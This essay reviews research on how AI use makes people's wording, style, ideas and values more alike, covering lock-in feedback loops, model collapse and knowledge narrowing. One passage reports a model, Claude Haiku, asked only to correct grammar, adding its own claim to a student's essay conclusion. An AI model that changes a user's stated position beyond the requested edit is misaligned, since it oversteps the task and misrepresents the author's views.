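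Homogenization is a measured fall in the differences between the texts, ideas or choices of different people. It can happen in one respect and not in another, such as in wording but not in ideas. Two letters to a newspaper about a new road may both use the word "crucial", one to say that the road will bring jobs and the other to say that the council must stop it. Two other letters may make the same argument without sharing any phrases.

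| What becomes alike | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | More people write "emphasize" | Count how often a word occurs before and after AI arrives |
| Style | Fewer texts are very simple or very complex | Score each text for complexity and compare the spread of scores |
| Ideas | Several writers choose the same plot | Convert texts into numbers that represent their meaning, or ask people to rate the variety |
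| Values | More essays take the same position on a moral question | Classify the position of each text, or compare writers from different cultures |

### Words that AI models favour

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the journalists' own to find the words that AI overuses. In 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 AI endings and 16 human ones. Words with this meaning were also among the most overused in 23 of the other languages, so the same overuse by one model can enter many languages at once.

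Juzek then checked how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose by 15.1% on average, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The AI-favoured words became more common in 26 languages, including German (up 71%) and English (up 26%), and less common in eight, including Persian (down 33%) and Japanese (down 30%).

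These figures don't prove that AI caused the change. The mix of news sources varied from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for that. Many of the words were also becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. The average rise shrinks to 9.9% when the list has 50 words per language instead of 20, so the change affects a small part of the vocabulary.

A journalist can also paste in AI text without adopting its words, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, using 824,634 podcast episodes that software had identified as unscripted. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had previously followed the same pattern. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" occurred in about 44% more science and technology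 episodes than estimated. The increase was just over 30% in education and business podcasts, with no increase in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

In another experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. People pick up words from each other too, but a popular chatbot can spread the same few words to millions.

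### Style after an AI rewrite

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), later published in Nature Human Behaviour, is the largest study of style. It covers more than 880,000 texts, most of them from several years of Reddit stories, local news articles and summaries of computer science papers. The researchers scored each text for complexity and calculated how widely the scores varied each month.

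The variation decreased in all three sources after ChatGPT's release. It was already decreasing in the computer science summaries, but the decline became almost three times as steep. Months with more AI-written text tended to precede further decreases in these summaries and in the Reddit stories. Local news showed no significant link of this kind, perhaps because editors already enforced a common style.

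Sourati and colleagues also tested rewriting directly by asking GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 to polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 summaries from before ChatGPT. They report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50%. Variance is based on squared distances from the average, so the typical distance fell by less, about 11 to 29%. Of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source in the main results, ten show a statistically significant fall in variance and one shows a fall that could be due to chance. Variance rose by 23% in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the summaries. The effect therefore depends on the model and the instruction, and newer models may behave differently.

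Rewriting also removed clues about the author. The researchers trained programs to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. For age group, the accuracy score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. For political affiliation, it fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The programs also classified authors as older, male or Democrats more often when given the rewritten texts. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the programs weren't trained on AI-edited text, so programs trained on such text might do better.

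AI suggestions can make writing styles converge by moving one group's style towards another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks related to their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions changed the Indian participants' writing more, moving it towards Western styles, but saved them less effort than they saved the Americans.

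### Ideas and opinions

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people wrote short stories and some were offered story ideas from an AI model. Readers judged the stories by writers with AI ideas to be more creative and enjoyable, especially when the writers were otherwise less creative. But these stories were more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers as a group get less variety.

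Later studies mostly also find that AI makes people's work more alike, although the average effect is small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. A conference version of the review, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

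Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks, such as finding uses for a paperclip. A specific problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on what the model suggests.

There is less evidence about values. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an AI model. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users of the model. But participants chose how much to use it, and about half of the 55 wrote most of the text on their own. People with weak opinions may have been more willing to let the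 model write the essay, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the neutrality the model caused.

The same researchers avoided this problem in a second test, with 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. Three AI models revised the essays using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions had changed their essays slightly and in different directions, but the models made larger changes in a common direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

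Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that AI rewriting preserves a text's core content, because the original and rewritten versions had very similar meanings by their measure. Both results can be right, because a change that hardly matters in one essay can narrow the range of opinions when a model makes it in thousands. Neither result shows that the essay writers changed their minds.

### How text length can look like convergence

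Most of this research on ideas turns texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, as Jiang and colleagues did with the answers of AI models. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that with some embedding programs, this score depends heavily on the length of the texts.

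In a simplified example, the first number in each list reflects what all English comments have in common, and the other two reflect the topic. A short comment about football might be (2, 1, 0) and one about cooking (2, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If longer texts contain more of the common part, longer comments on the same topics might be (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their similarity rises to 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, even though football and cooking are no more alike.

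Liu and Shu tested how text length affects similarity scores by cutting 20,000 real Reddit comments to different lengths. With the embedding program DeBERTa, average similarity was 0.904 for the first 10 words and 0.968 for the first 150. The commenters and topics were the same at both lengths.

An earlier study by Liu had concluded that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. The comments' average length had fallen from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off, and their measured similarity had followed the same pattern. The analysis compared similarity with a projection of the earlier fall, so the levelling off appeared as a sudden rise. To test the conclusion, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The replacements had nothing else in common with the originals, yet they reproduced 81% of the reported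 difference between conservatives and liberals. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference disappeared.

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings in this way and rated ten as having at least a medium risk of this problem. Six of those ten compare different periods, and the length of people's texts may have changed between them. Experiments that randomly assign people to groups are safer, particularly when they use programs designed to compare sentences. Doshi and Hauser's result held when Liu and Shu repeated the measurement with three different programs, although the stories written with AI ideas were 10 to 17% longer.

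The real-world part of the review by de Rooij and Biskjaer deserves more caution, because it includes comparisons of essays from before and after AI tools became common. The flaw doesn't affect the word counts by Juzek and by Yakura and colleagues. It also doesn't affect the study by Sourati and colleagues, which measured the spread of complexity scores, not the cosine similarity between texts.

### Programmers who share habits but not methods

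Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code, because two programs can use the same names for different methods. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from data.

Many of these programs need a "seed", a number that lets others reproduce their random steps, and they increasingly use the same one. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of programs with a seed used 42, and 91.9% did in May 2026. According to the article's regression, the share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 afterwards.

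The code as a whole also became more alike, but by much less. The average difference in wording between two entries in the same contest fell by about 9% over three and a half years, relative to the earlier trend. Variable names and the commands for loading data and drawing charts converged most. The choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge, and Burtch found no significant fall in the variety of overall approaches.

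Burtch attributes the pattern to what people leave the AI to decide. A contestant may tell it which algorithm to use but say nothing about the seed, so the AI fills in its usual one. This explanation would also fit the experiments on writing. A person who asks for a plot leaves the idea to the model, while someone who asks for a better opening sentence leaves only the wording.

The finding about approaches is less certain than the one about wording. The estimate for the average difference between approaches is uncertain enough that approaches could have been converging as fast as wording. A second measure, the number of distinct directions the entries cover, shows a clearer gap between approaches and wording. Approaches were also slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written comments. Burtch used embeddings over several years, so changes in program length could have hidden real convergence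 or created a false appearance of it. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed, an incentive that someone writing a routine report doesn't have.

### Whether people change back

Writing would be locked in if it became more alike and then stayed that way even if people stopped using AI or models started to write differently, with nobody forcing people to keep the style. Growing similarity in a given year isn't yet lock-in, because it may be temporary, as fashions in clothes often are.

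The increase did not last for at least one word, "delve". Its use in the podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 30% below it in business. The fall began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and as more people recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing. GPT-5 also uses the word much less than earlier models did. Yakura and colleagues cannot tell which of these changes mattered most. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

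In one experiment, students' ideas remained more alike after they stopped using ChatGPT than those of students who had worked without it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students creative tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a pen. For five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. On day 7 and about a month later, everyone worked without it. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity largely disappeared, but in the final test their ideas had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the other group. The two groups had started out almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.36.

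This is the most direct evidence that homogenization can outlast the use of AI, but the group of students was small and the final test was a single task about uses for a sponge. The students could presumably also use ChatGPT outside the experiment during that month. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a similar carry-over in the few studies in their review that tested for it, and Dolan reports that this conclusion is tentative.

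A mathematical model helps to show what a longer study would need to measure. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) assume that each writer has a preferred style and an AI model has its own. In the simplest version with personal preferences, a writer's style gradually approaches a mixture of the two:

long-run style = (1 − λ) × the writer's preference + λ × the AI model's style

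Here λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose that, where either word would fit, Anna chooses "however" over "but" 80% of the time, Ben 20% and the AI model 60%. If λ is 0.5, Anna ends up at 70% and Ben at 40%, so the gap narrows from 60 percentage points to 30. If λ is 1, both end up at 60%.

If the pressure then disappears, Anna and Ben gradually return to 80% and 20%, because their preferences never change in the model. There is no lock-in, however long they have used the AI. But if years of practice had moved their actual preferences to 70% and 40%, the gap would stay at 30 points after the AI was gone. A person who learned to write with AI from the start might never have formed a different preference.

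Pressure to write alike could also come from other people. Teachers and employers may come to expect the smooth style that AI produces, which would give even writers who don't use AI a reason to imitate it. Using a mathematical model, Thejaswi and colleagues show that writers can conform more than is good for everyone, because each gains from sounding clear and fluent but ignores how much others value variety. They also find that AI models adapted to each writer can preserve differences that one shared model would remove. They tested these results only with simulated writers.

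The experiments that removed the chatbot followed people for a few minutes or about a month. To tell a temporary habit from soft lock-in, researchers would need to follow people for years after they stopped using AI or moved to a model with a clearly different style. They would also need to study newcomers, such as children who don't use AI. If these children learned its style from parents and teachers who once used AI, the style could persist through social learning alone.

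### AI and minority languages

For a small language, AI could reduce variety in two opposite ways. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) discusses both, with Hakka, a Chinese language spoken by a minority in Taiwan, as its example.

If AI models handle Hakka badly, a speaker who needs help with a form or a school assignment may switch to a larger language. People then write less Hakka, so developers have less text with which to improve the models. If the models handle Hakka well but always produce one standard variety, speakers may use the language more, which could help it survive, but its dialects may become more alike.

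Chang suggests that developers collect material from different dialects, age groups and places, and let Hakka communities decide how to use it and correct the results. Giving a model more facts may not be enough. In experiments that Chang cites, web search improved models' answers to factual questions about cultures, but their writing did not seem to show more familiarity with those cultures and sometimes relied more on stereotypes.

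The article makes eight predictions for other researchers to test, but it has no data on Hakka speakers. One prediction is that people who are able and willing to use a minority language will switch to a larger one more often when AI performs poorly in the minority language. A fair test would have to count the tasks people complete in Hakka and the dialects they use, because a model can generate any amount of Hakka text that nobody reads.

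A shift between languages could be much harder to reverse than a fashion for certain words. English speakers can easily stop saying "delve" because they still know the alternatives. If parents stop speaking Hakka at home because another language is more useful, their children may never learn it, and a better AI model 30 years later would have few fluent speakers left to help. This could happen without any authority forbidding the language. AI could help in the meantime, for instance by letting a teenager who understands her grandmother's Hakka practise speaking it, but the family would still have to speak Hakka together.

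## What happens when AI learns from culture it has already shaped

AI models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write and form opinions with the help of AI models. This feedback loop could make a temporary convergence last, because each new model would learn the influence of earlier ones as if it were simply what people think. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that found AI-generated material in 74.2% of newly published web pages.

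Researchers worry about three different outcomes.

| Name | Who learns from whom | Feared result |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in hypothesis | People and models learn from each other | A false belief becomes fixed, and new evidence hardly changes it |
| Model collapse | Models learn from the output of earlier models | Later models lose rare content and make more errors |
| Knowledge collapse | People get most of their information from models | People come across a shrinking range of ideas |

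### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the feedback loop between people and AI will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. Their mathematical model shows how this could happen even if everybody is honest and keeps collecting evidence.

Suppose ten gardeners who never talk to each other all ask the same AI how many days a type of tomato takes to ripen.

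1. Each gardener grows the tomato, gets a slightly different result because of the weather, and keeps a private average of her own results.
2. She tells the AI what she now believes and how sure she is.
3. The AI combines the ten reports and sends everyone its conclusion.
4. She combines this conclusion with her private average, becomes surer, and reports her new belief to the AI in a later round.

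When a user treats an AI's conclusion as independent evidence, she counts some of the same evidence again, because the conclusion already reflects her earlier report. The AI makes the same mistake when she reports her new belief, which already reflects the AI's earlier conclusion.

How far this goes depends on two trust weights. A weight of 0.3 means that the listener counts the other side's evidence at 30% of its claimed strength. At a weight of 1 the listener counts it in full, and above 1 the listener trusts the other side more than itself. When one gardener's result passes through the AI and back to the whole group, its total weight changes by this factor:

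number of users × the AI's trust in each user × the users' trust in the AI

Qiu and colleagues write this factor as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N counts the AI as well as the users. With ten users and both weights at 0.3, the factor is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9. With both weights at 0.35, it is 1.225. The table shows the weight of a single result's echo after several trips around the loop, relative to an original weight of 1.

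| Trips around the loop | Both weights 0.3 | Both weights 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.225 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 0.005 | about 25,500 |

Below 1, each echo dies away. The gardeners become too confident, but old and new results end up with similar weights, so the group's belief still approaches the truth. Above 1, the echoes keep growing. The early results have been echoed the most times, so they permanently outweigh later ones, and the group settles on a value that reflects chance variation in its first harvests.

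The theorem as printed refers to each user's private average, but that average always approaches the truth as results accumulate. The claim makes sense only for the combined beliefs, which include what users have heard from the AI, and the proof concerns those beliefs.

### How demanding the condition is

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the AI trusts each user as much in a large group as in a small one. If it instead gives the whole group the weight of one fully trusted source, each of 10 users gets a weight of 0.1, and each of 100 gets 0.01. The number of users times the AI's trust in each is always 1, so the factor equals the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many of them there are.

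Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink in this way. They point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. They don't estimate either weight for a real chatbot. Trusting an AI more than oneself is plausible, though, since many people reasonably do so on tax or medicine.

The "false" belief may also be nearly right. The theorem shows that the group will never settle on exactly the true value, but it doesn't give the size of the error. According to the model's equations, ten gardeners with both weights at 0.35 end up with a belief about as accurate as 20 rounds of results from all ten would give, with a typical error about 7% of that in a single harvest. The greater danger is that the early evidence misleads everyone in the same way. If the first 20 summers were unusually cold, the gardeners would agree on too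 long a ripening time, and later warm summers would hardly change their minds.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only while trust in the AI stays high enough. Suppose that after 50 trips around the loop the gardeners cut their trust in the AI from 0.35 to 0.1. The factor falls to 0.35, and an echo that had grown to 25,500 shrinks back to its original weight in about ten more trips. The model's users never cut their trust because they never notice that their own harvests keep contradicting the AI, but real gardeners might notice.

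### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to see how the loop affects opinions expressed in words. The same model also played an authority, which took its opinions from the simulated people even though their instructions described it as an expert. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their beliefs.

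The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether population decline is good for future generations, and another was whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. On all four, the agents converged to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

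The instructions probably contributed to this. Agents had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, could not answer that the issue was complex, and received no new evidence. Some of the convergence may also reflect the model's own leanings, since every agent ran on the same model. Comparing these runs with ones in which the authority could not see the agents' beliefs would help separate the effect of those leanings from the effect of feedback from the agents to the authority.

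Groups of AI agents also converge on factual questions, where answers can be checked. In experiments in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that started mostly right moved towards the truth, while groups that started mostly wrong settled confidently on a wrong answer. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 did not help. Nor did hiding how confident the other agents were, which suggests that the agents were following the majority.

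Real people may converge less readily than simulated ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups revised stories. Groups made up only of AI agents lost variety, while groups that included people balanced creativity and variety better. However, the article also cites Glickman and Sharot's finding that interacting with AI can amplify small biases in human judgement.

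### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. Users got free access to the models through a separate website in return for sharing their conversations.

The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts inside broader clusters. "Prenatal checkup", for example, might belong to a cluster about pregnancy, which in turn belongs to one about health. They then scored how far apart the concepts in users' messages were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). At 0.5, two randomly chosen concepts typically share a cluster of only about 2,300 concepts. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

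| What the researchers tested | Result for these topics |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Trend before and after three model updates | Turned downward each time |
| Effect of updates on the most active users | Diversity fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The hypothesis predicts that diversity will fall for both groups of users, so the rise among GPT-3.5 users counts against it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a division of labour between the two models may explain part, but not all, of the difference. When they included all topics, diversity fell for both groups.

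The updates provide stronger evidence because most other influences, such as users discovering new uses for a chatbot, change gradually. A sudden bend in the trend on the day of an update therefore suggests the update caused it. But for one of the three updates, the result depended on how the researchers measured diversity.

They also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether the same people's messages became less diverse after updates. The estimated change in diversity was negative in all six versions of this analysis, but statistically significant in only two. Since the six versions use overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate studies would be.

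Even a real drop after an update would not demonstrate the whole feedback loop. A new version may write in a different style or be better at certain tasks, which could change what people ask about. To demonstrate the loop, researchers would have to show that the new version learned opinions the old one had spread. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised trials, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

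Other researchers do not seem to have repeated the test. But in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the WildChat users most closely resembled Copilot's most active ones, which suggests they are not typical. They also found that Copilot users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. The falling diversity among GPT-4 users could also reflect a change in who was using GPT-4. The analysis of individual users guards against this, and its results are weaker.

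Hicke and Tomlinson studied the tasks people brought to the chatbot and how they wrote, but not their values, so the results don't refute the lock-in hypothesis. The results do show that individual habits change little. Hicke and Tomlinson cite another study of WildChat, by Zhu and colleagues, in which users settled into their ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations. Such habits can persist without any feedback loop.

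### When models learn from models

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that AI models get worse when each new one learns from the output of the one before. This is called model collapse, and it can happen without any change in people's beliefs. Rare content disappears first, because a model produces common things too often and rare things too seldom.

Chance alone can have this effect. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 recipes, one of which is for nettle soup. It then writes 1,000 new recipes, choosing the dish for each at random, with odds that match each dish's share of the originals. The next model learns only from these. There is a 37% chance that none of the new recipes is for nettle soup, and then no later model can learn it. After ten rounds, the chance that nettle soup has disappeared is about 84%.

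Keeping human writing in the training data limits this loss. If 100 of the 1,000 recipes in each round are a random selection from the original collection, a lost dish has about a 10% chance of returning in each round. If developers keep the whole original collection and only add to it, the dish never disappears. Hodel and West (2025) report in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* that several studies have found that real data reduces collapse, and that in practice AI text accumulates alongside human text rather than replacing it. The early experiments are therefore better read as a worst case than as a forecast. Leading models have also improved greatly since 2024, even as AI text has spread across the web.

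Hodel and West tested whether having several models also helps. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, the copies wrote continuations of real passages, and the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided these texts among the copies as training data for the next round. They then measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had the most data, but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best on average. The group of 16 started poorly because each model had little data, but improved over time.

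Having several models helped more when the models were larger, and larger models deteriorated faster on their own. It still helped when 10% of the data in each round was real text, and it helped more than adding that text did. But even the larger models had only 350 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the copies differed only in their training data.

Training on human text is a weaker remedy for the loop Qiu and colleagues describe. Developers can try to filter out model-written essays, but no filter can detect opinions that people picked up from a model and put in their own words. Text written before ChatGPT's release in 2022 avoids this problem, but models also have to learn about what has happened since.

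### Whether the range of accessible knowledge is shrinking

People's knowledge could narrow even if models stayed accurate and every original source survived. Peterson calls this knowledge collapse and defines it as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026). A library may still have a book on an unusual farming method, but fewer people will come across it if asking an AI is much easier than visiting the library.

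In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models make about the same subject. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics in many different ways, split 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped the claims with the same meaning.

The measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the model's actual claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, its diversity falls to about 2.6, although it still makes all four.

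Models from 2025 were generally more diverse than those from late 2022, except for the Qwen family from China. This increase is the best evidence against a steady narrowing, because AI text was spreading across the web during that period. But every system was less diverse than the top 40 results of a Google search. Part of that gap may arise because a model is a single source, while the search results are 40 pages by different authors. Larger models were also less diverse than smaller ones. On topics specific to a country, the models' knowledge matched the English Wikipedia better than the Wikipedia in the local language, so some countries may lose more than others.

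Some narrowing happens before a model is released. Peter and colleagues asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 variations of the question. They compared versions of the models trained only to predict text with versions trained further to answer users well. The further training changed which of 48 topics the models mentioned and reduced the variety of their answers. A model specially trained on climate questions kept a broader range. This kind of narrowing doesn't require a feedback loop, and a developer could reduce it in the next model. It can also be desirable, for example when training removes false or abusive answers.

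Wright and colleagues found that models gave more diverse answers when they could draw on web pages. That benefit depends on the web remaining diverse. Satharasi and Iyengar report that English Wikipedia articles were becoming more alike even before the public had chatbots, and they suspect earlier language software. But they measured similarity with embeddings, so longer articles could have produced the same trend, as Liu and Shu showed for Reddit comments. The trend is also poor evidence that chatbots made articles more alike, since it began before they were available.

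None of these studies measures what people themselves know. A person who asks an AI about ten subjects she would never have looked up may learn more than before, even if millions of others get the same ten answers.

### What could break the loop

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, new observations are not enough to correct a false belief. The gardeners get new results in every round but stay wrong because they blend these results with an AI answer that they trust too much. To correct themselves, they would have to compare the answer with their results and trust it less when it keeps failing to match them.

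Replacing a belief can take a very long time when it supports many others. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes culture as a system of beliefs, practices and objects that support one another until tensions between them force a larger change. For example, Ptolemy's model of the heavens placed the Earth at the centre, and astronomers kept adding circles to make it fit what they saw, until it became so complicated that a rival model could replace it. About 1,400 years passed between Ptolemy and Copernicus. AI could speed up such changes by finding contradictions sooner, or slow them down by making it easier to patch old beliefs.

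Developers can also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. If a model writes software, for instance, the program can run it and reward the model only if it works, regardless of what people believe. Qiu and colleagues mention abilities that models acquire independently of people as one force against lock-in. Such training should help most in mathematics and programming, and less in sciences where experiments are slow. No program can check whether population decline is good, so the loop is less constrained on moral and political questions.

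Better data selection could remove the double counting. If each gardener reported only her own harvests, the AI could combine the results correctly no matter how much the gardeners trusted it. A developer could ask people for their views before they see the model's answer, or give more weight to measurements than to opinions about them. For most text on the web, though, nobody recorded whether the writer had consulted an AI.

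Competition between models helps only if they learn from different sources. Suppose the ten gardeners split evenly between two AIs, with both trust weights still at 0.35. If each AI learns only from its own five users, the factor is 5 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.61, so the echoes die away. If both learn from all ten gardeners, the factor is 1.225, the same as with one AI. Real developers train on overlapping collections of web text, which is closer to the second case.

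Different models can still correct some of each other's random errors, as they did in Hodel and West's experiment, but they are much less able to correct misconceptions they share. In *One Axis, No Brake*, groups of different models scored 0.60 to 0.66 on a test of common misconceptions after discussing the questions, lower than the 0.71 to 0.77 that the best member of each group scored alone. When only a minority of models had the right answer, the majority overruled them in at least 71% of cases.

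Finally, some people value being different. Jansson gives the example of ripped jeans, which expressed rebellion in the punk era and later became ordinary fashion. For someone who wants to stand out, a style becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, which is the opposite of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. Artists, entrepreneurs and researchers often have a similar reason to look for what others have missed, and their work gives later models something new to learn from. But they can only avoid a common idea if they know it is common, which is hard to tell from a private chat with an AI. AI companies could help by telling users how many others got the same answer.

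## Whether plough farming left gender norms that lasted for centuries

AI chatbots are too new for anyone to know whether habits people learn from them could last for generations. Economists have looked for similar lasting effects in much older customs, including beliefs about women's work. In surveys from 1999 to 2004, 3.6% of people in Iceland agreed that when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women, compared with 99.6% in Egypt.

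In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed that differences in gender norms go back to how people's ancestors farmed. Women could do much of the work with hoes and digging sticks. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes grip and upper-body strength, which gave men an advantage. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which women and children usually did, and a mother cannot safely mind a small child while driving an ox. In ploughing societies, men therefore worked in the fields and women worked at home, and people came to see this as natural. Boserup thought that this belief could outlast the farming. If so, it would be a case of soft lock-in through social learning, because people would still hold the belief when their work no longer involved ploughs.

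### Comparing countries

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea with a database of 1,265 pre-industrial societies. Of the 1,156 with information on ploughing, 159 used the plough. Women did a smaller share of the farm work in these societies than in those without the plough, by 0.88 points on a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women farm). The economists then matched the societies to 7,612 languages and to maps of where people live today to estimate what share of each country's population descends from plough users.

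Women's labour force participation in 2000 averaged 51%. It was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in a country with similar income, climate and history where nobody's ancestors had. The share of firms with a female owner was about 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament was about 5 points lower. But ancestral plough use explained only 6% of the variation between countries in women's participation.

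Cause and effect could also run the other way, if societies that already kept women at home adopted the plough sooner. To deal with this, Alesina and colleagues used soil and climate, which no society chose because of its views on women. Wheat, barley and rye benefit greatly from ploughing, while sorghum and millet, which are also cereals and have similar yields, benefit less. Societies on land suited to the first three crops were much more likely to use ploughs. When the researchers used only the differences in plough use that the crops predict, the estimated effect on women's participation rose to about 22 points.

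This method works only if the crops affected women's work solely through the plough, and the study's own figures give some reason to doubt this. More women work today in countries where people's ancestors lived on land suited to sorghum and millet, but such land did not make ploughing significantly less likely, so something else about those places probably matters too. The results for firm ownership and parliament do not show this inconsistency.

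### The daughters of immigrants

Alesina and colleagues list three ways an old division of labour could persist, so a difference between countries need not come from beliefs. A society may write the division into laws on property or voting, which would make it partly enforced. Its economy may specialise in industries that need physical strength. Or people may keep using a rule of thumb they learned from their parents.

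To isolate the last of these, the economists used surveys from 1994 to 2011 to study women born in the United States to immigrant parents. These women lived under the same national laws, but their parents came from countries with different farming histories. The comparison also accounted for differences between states.

| Women compared | Fall in labour force participation with full plough ancestry |
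|---|---|
| All women, by father's country | 4.4 points |
| All women, both parents from the same country | 6.2 points |
| Married women, by father's country | 9.4 points |
| Married women, both parents from the same country | 13.6 points |

Married women were also 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force if their husband's parents came from a country whose whole population descended from plough users. Children of immigrants in Europe held less equal views of men and women if their families came from ploughing cultures.

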